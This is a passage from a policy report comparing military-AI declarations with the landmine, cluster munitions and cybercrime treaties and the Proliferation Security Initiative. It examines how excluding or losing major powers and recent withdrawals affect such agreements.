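His argument is most persuasive for reciprocal restraint, since governments cannot agree on mutual limits with an absent rival. It also allows for some of the flexibility that Gilligan recommends. The report includes a suggestion that any approach should take account of states' different security environments and how far each has brought AI into its armed forces. Different obligations might attract more members, but a country next to Russia would be unlikely to accept stricter limits than Russia does.

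Guterres also encouraged regional organisations to develop their own confidence-building measures. These could be easier to agree on than global ones, because a smaller group can fit them to local dangers. But those dangers often come from a hostile state in the same region, which may not join. South Korea could agree on warning procedures with Japan, for example, and still have no way to explain a drone accident to North Korea.

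An inclusive process could still fail to produce any limits, since Russia opposes new restrictions even in the GGE, where it has a seat. The other governments would then have to decide whether to accept limits without Russia.

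## What do earlier agreements made without major powers show?

Russia, China and the United States never joined the 1997 landmine treaty. Five countries near Russia have left it, but 162 countries still belong. Countries kept joining the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime without Russia, which then persuaded the United Nations to write a second cybercrime treaty. The Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort to stop shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction, did not need North Korea or Iran to join because they were among its targets.

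The landmine and cybercrime treaties are imperfect precedents for REAIM because Russia was free to join when governments made them. They are better evidence of the effects of a major power staying out than of hosts excluding one.

| Agreement | Who was outside | Excluded or stayed out | What it asks for | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Russia, China, United States | Stayed out | Give up antipersonnel mines | 162 members; five have left |
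| Cluster munitions convention, 2008 | Russia, China, United States | Stayed out | Give up cluster munitions | More than 110 members; Lithuania has left |
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | Russia, China | Russia helped prepare it and stayed out; China never joined | Outlaw computer crime and share evidence | 82 members; a rival UN treaty is not yet in force |
| PSI, 2003 | North Korea, Iran, China | The first two were targets; China stayed out | Stop shipments of dangerous weapons | More than 100 participants, including Russia |

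### How did the landmine treaty begin?

In the mid-1990s, campaigners tried to ban antipersonnel mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the GGE on LAWS now meets. The treaty's parties decided by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed only to restrict the mines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately. They adopted the treaty banning the mines in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December.

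The Mine Ban Treaty's obligations go far beyond anything in the AI texts. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer mines that a victim sets off. They must also destroy their stocks within four years, clear mined land and help survivors. The treaty allows no reservations, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

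Abramson (2026) recalls in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that President Bill Clinton was an early champion of a mine ban, but the United States stayed out of the treaty because it said it still needed mines in Korea. Egypt and Iran still object that governments negotiated the treaty outside the UN, and Russia objects to REAIM partly for the same reason.

### Did the treaty influence countries that never joined?

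Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty have kept their promises, and 94 of them have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The exceptions are Greece and Ukraine, which missed their deadlines in 2008 and 2010 respectively and still hold about 3.6 million mines.

The evidence on countries outside the treaty is more mixed:

- **Stocks.** ICBL-CMC estimated that non-members had about 160 million mines in 1999 and may now have fewer than 50 million. But nearly all of the fall comes from a new figure for China, from 110 million to "less than" five million. China supplied the new figure in 2014, and nobody outside knows how it counted. Russia still has 26.5 million.
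- **Production.** More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and about 40 have stopped, including the non-members Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Of the 12 still on the list of producers, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active.
- **Trade.** At least nine non-members, including Russia and China, formally suspended exports. From 1999 until the United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, the campaigners did not conclusively document a single transfer between states.
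- **Use.** The United States used these mines only once between the treaty's adoption and 2025, in Afghanistan in 2002. Russia has laid at least 13 types in Ukraine, and Iran and North Korea have recently laid mines along their borders.

The mine trade is the best evidence that the treaty had some influence on countries outside it. But the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the wider campaign against mines deserves some of the credit. Iran says it stopped exporting mines in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later found Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. In August 2025, Iran's defence ministry was advertising two types for export.

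The treaty seems to have had the most influence on governments that already cared what its members thought. American restraint also depended on who was president. Abramson reports that in December 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the previous administration's limits on where American forces could use mines.

The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the treaty, and votes in favour rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024. More than a dozen countries voted for the resolution before joining the treaty, including Estonia and Finland, which have since left it. Russia used to abstain, but in 2024 it cast the only vote against the resolution.

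Casualties are harder to interpret. The number recorded each year fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose as new wars began. It reached 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020, according to *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. About half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty.

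The total also includes casualties from unexploded shells and from improvised mines, which armed groups often make themselves. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) attributed 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024 to factory-made antipersonnel mines. That was three times as many as in 2020, so improvised mines alone do not explain the recent increase.

### Why did five members leave?

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later, although he said Finland faced no immediate military threat.

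| Date of exit | Country | Date of notice |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 |
| 10 January 2026 | Finland | 10 July 2025 |
| 20 February 2026 | Poland | 20 August 2025 |

These were the treaty's first withdrawals. Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to produce mines. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined at around the same time, according to the demining charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). They partly made up for the number of states lost, but not for those states' military importance.

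The pattern fits the exit model, in which the members most likely to fight an outsider leave first. At the start of 2025, eight members had a land border with Russia. Five left, and a sixth, Ukraine, said it was suspending the treaty. Only Norway and Russia's ally Belarus stayed. No member elsewhere has left, so the departures have not yet spread as they can in the model.

But Russia's absence alone cannot explain the exits. All five countries had joined between 2003 and 2012, knowing that Russia was outside and had millions of mines. Their estimate of the danger rose after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

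Their armed forces had also seen little need to leave. In January 2024 Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said his country had far more efficient weapons than landmines. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. The Finnish forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability.

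In the three months between Merilo's advice and the ministers' recommendation, Donald Trump returned to office and briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine. The ministers may have become less confident of American protection, though they did not give this as a reason. They may also have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they were preparing for war. Either way, a government can leave an agreement to keep the option of using a weapon, even if its generals say they can manage without it.

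The five might have left the treaty even if Russia had been a member. Russia had broken its 1994 promise not to use force against Ukraine, so its neighbours would have had good reason to doubt a Russian promise about mines.

#### How did the other members react?

The remaining members protested mildly. At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. Human Rights Watch (2025) had urged governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals. Many members are allies of the five countries and share their fear of Russia, so shaming them is awkward. Even MAG, which regretted the Baltic withdrawals, acknowledged the "legitimate fears" of Russia's neighbours.

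Ukraine's case shows that a strict exit rule can achieve little in wartime. The treaty requires six months' notice to leave and does not let a country leave while it is in an armed conflict. Ukraine therefore told the UN in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the war ended. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this, but had no practical way to make Ukraine comply.

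### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. MAG notes that the landmine ban inspired this convention. Russia, China and the United States did not join it either.

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which no country had left before. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, twelve days before the four defence ministers made their recommendation on mines. The government argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that a country preparing to defend itself should not give up an effective weapon. Lithuania had no cluster munitions at the time, so leaving the convention ended its commitment without immediately adding to its military capability.

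Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland never joined, so they did not need to leave. The states most exposed to a country outside a treaty can decide not to sign it, and that attracts much less attention than a withdrawal.

### Did Russia get the cybercrime treaty it wanted?

The Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union, produced the Budapest Convention in 2001. Countries that join the convention outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, and help each other obtain electronic evidence. Russia helped prepare the text but was the only member of the Council that never signed it, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* (2026), an explainer by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza.

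Russian officials thought one article infringed their country's sovereignty. The article lets investigators obtain some data stored abroad if a person with the legal right to disclose it agrees. Alexander Seger, former head of the secretariat of the convention's committee, has said that Russia misread the article. The Council expelled Russia in 2022, so Russia would now probably need an invitation to join the convention.

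The convention has grown to 82 members without Russia, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. Police in one member country can use it to get evidence from any other, whether or not Russia takes part. Russia's absence still limits the convention, because many criminal hackers work from Russia and the convention does not oblige Russia to help foreign police.

Russia responded by promoting a treaty of its own. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. Western governments had opposed the idea but took part in the talks and pushed for a narrower text. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024.

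Russia achieved one of its main aims, a global treaty under the UN, but got much less of the content it wanted. It had asked for offences covering extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities. The final text mainly covers hacking, fraud and the sexual abuse of children online. It also lets a country refuse a request it believes is meant for political persecution. In the last days of the talks, Iran tried to remove a human rights safeguard and was heavily outvoted.

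Critics of the UN text still have reason to worry. Governments can use it to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that gives long sentences for political speech could ask for evidence in those cases, though others could refuse. Countries must also be able to intercept internet traffic in real time, but the Budapest Convention has a similar requirement.

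#### Where the two treaties stand

| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2004 | No; it needs 40 ratifications |
| Support | 82 members | 96 signatories, three ratifications |
| Russia | Never signed | Signed, not ratified |
| Iran and North Korea | Not members | Signed, not ratified |
| United States | Member | Has not signed |

The figures for the UN convention come from Propp (2026), *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Signing only shows that a government is considering the treaty, so the UN convention's rivalry with the Budapest Convention is more nominal than practical. Many governments evidently see no need to choose between the two. Britain, France and Germany belong to the Budapest Convention and have signed the UN one. The American government told The Record in October 2025 that it was still reviewing the UN text.

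Only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam have ratified the UN cybercrime convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that all three opted out of the paragraph on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected three articles. Russia, which started the process, plans to ratify with its own reservations. Allowing such exceptions can attract governments to a broad treaty, but each one then accepts somewhat different obligations. The landmine treaty, by contrast, allows no reservations.

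Russia is still seeking the offences it failed to get into the UN Cybercrime Convention. In June 2026 it proposed a supplementary protocol covering extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The proposal also included a general clause for other intentional acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. China wants to outlaw deliberately spreading false information with AI.

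The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants governments to show first that neither the convention nor any other agreement already covers the problem. This is a sensible test for AI because the convention does not depend on a particular technology, so fraud committed with a chatbot still counts as fraud.

Governments will meet in Vienna in January 2027. RAPSI reported that a Russian foreign ministry official called this the start of negotiations, but Propp describes it as a meeting to consider whether to negotiate.

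Russia could try the same approach with AI, although its recent UN resolution on civilian AI does not open treaty negotiations. The cybercrime case suggests that a state that stays out of one agreement may be able to start negotiations on another, but that governments opposed to those negotiations can still change the result by taking part.

### When was leaving countries out the right choice?

In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States let the missiles go because it had no legal grounds to seize them. In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, and that September the United States and ten of its allies published the initiative's principles.

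Participants in the PSI agree to search suspicious ships that fly their flags or enter their ports, to consider letting other participants board their ships, and to share information. The PSI creates no new legal duties and has no secretariat. In form, it resembles the AI declarations more closely than the landmine or cybercrime treaties do.

The principles do not name any country, but American officials made clear that North Korea and Iran were among their main concerns. Including North Korea would have defeated the purpose, since it could have warned its smugglers. The founders needed cooperation from the countries whose ports and flags the smugglers used. In 2004 the United States signed boarding agreements with Liberia and Panama, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships.

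Russia joined the PSI in May 2004 despite doubts about its legality. It accepted principles that eleven other governments had already written without it and outside the UN, a procedure much like the one it now condemns in REAIM. Although its relations with the West were far better then, Russia was willing to join on the founders' terms when it shared their aim of keeping nuclear weapons from spreading.

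Governments keep most PSI interceptions secret, so it is hard to tell how much the PSI has achieved. In October 2003 Germany and Italy diverted a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. American officials counted this as a success for the PSI, but some people involved said it came from an earlier intelligence operation.

In a better example from 2011, an American destroyer followed a North Korean ship that officials suspected of taking missile technology to Myanmar. The ship was flying the flag of Belize, which agreed that the Americans could board it. The captain refused, but the ship turned back. None of this stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons, though it probably made some of its trade slower and more expensive.

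The nearest AI equivalent to the PSI would be an agreement to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to sanctioned countries, or to share information about North Korean hackers who misuse commercial models. Leaving North Korea out of either would clearly make sense. But the REAIM texts and the Political Declaration are about how governments use their own systems, so the PSI is a weak argument for keeping a country out of those discussions.

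### What carries over to AI?

Landmine campaigners can count destroyed mines, photograph new ones and sometimes read the year of manufacture on the casing. Even so, their estimate of China's stock changed by more than 100 million mines. Outsiders would find software much harder to count, because an army can copy or change it without leaving anything visible.

The Claymore mine raises a problem closer to that of autonomous weapons. The landmine treaty allows soldiers to set it off by hand but bans them from using a tripwire, although the device is the same. Similarly, operators might set a drone to wait for a person to approve each target or to attack without approval. An investigator may find a tripwire after a battle, but operators can change a software setting in seconds, and the army under investigation may hold the only record of it.

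Leaving an AI agreement is also much easier than leaving the landmine treaty. The five governments that left the treaty went through their parliaments, notified the UN and waited six months. Campaigners used the time to organise a petition with more than 80,000 signatures, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a statement of concern. No government changed its mind, but each had to defend its decision in public.

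A government can leave REAIM by not endorsing its next document. One that has endorsed the Political Declaration can stay on the list while changing its internal rules, perhaps without telling anyone. The number of governments behind an AI declaration could therefore stay the same long after some of them had stopped following it. Membership of the landmine treaty is a better guide to what governments intend, because Russia's neighbours had to leave it before they could lawfully lay mines.
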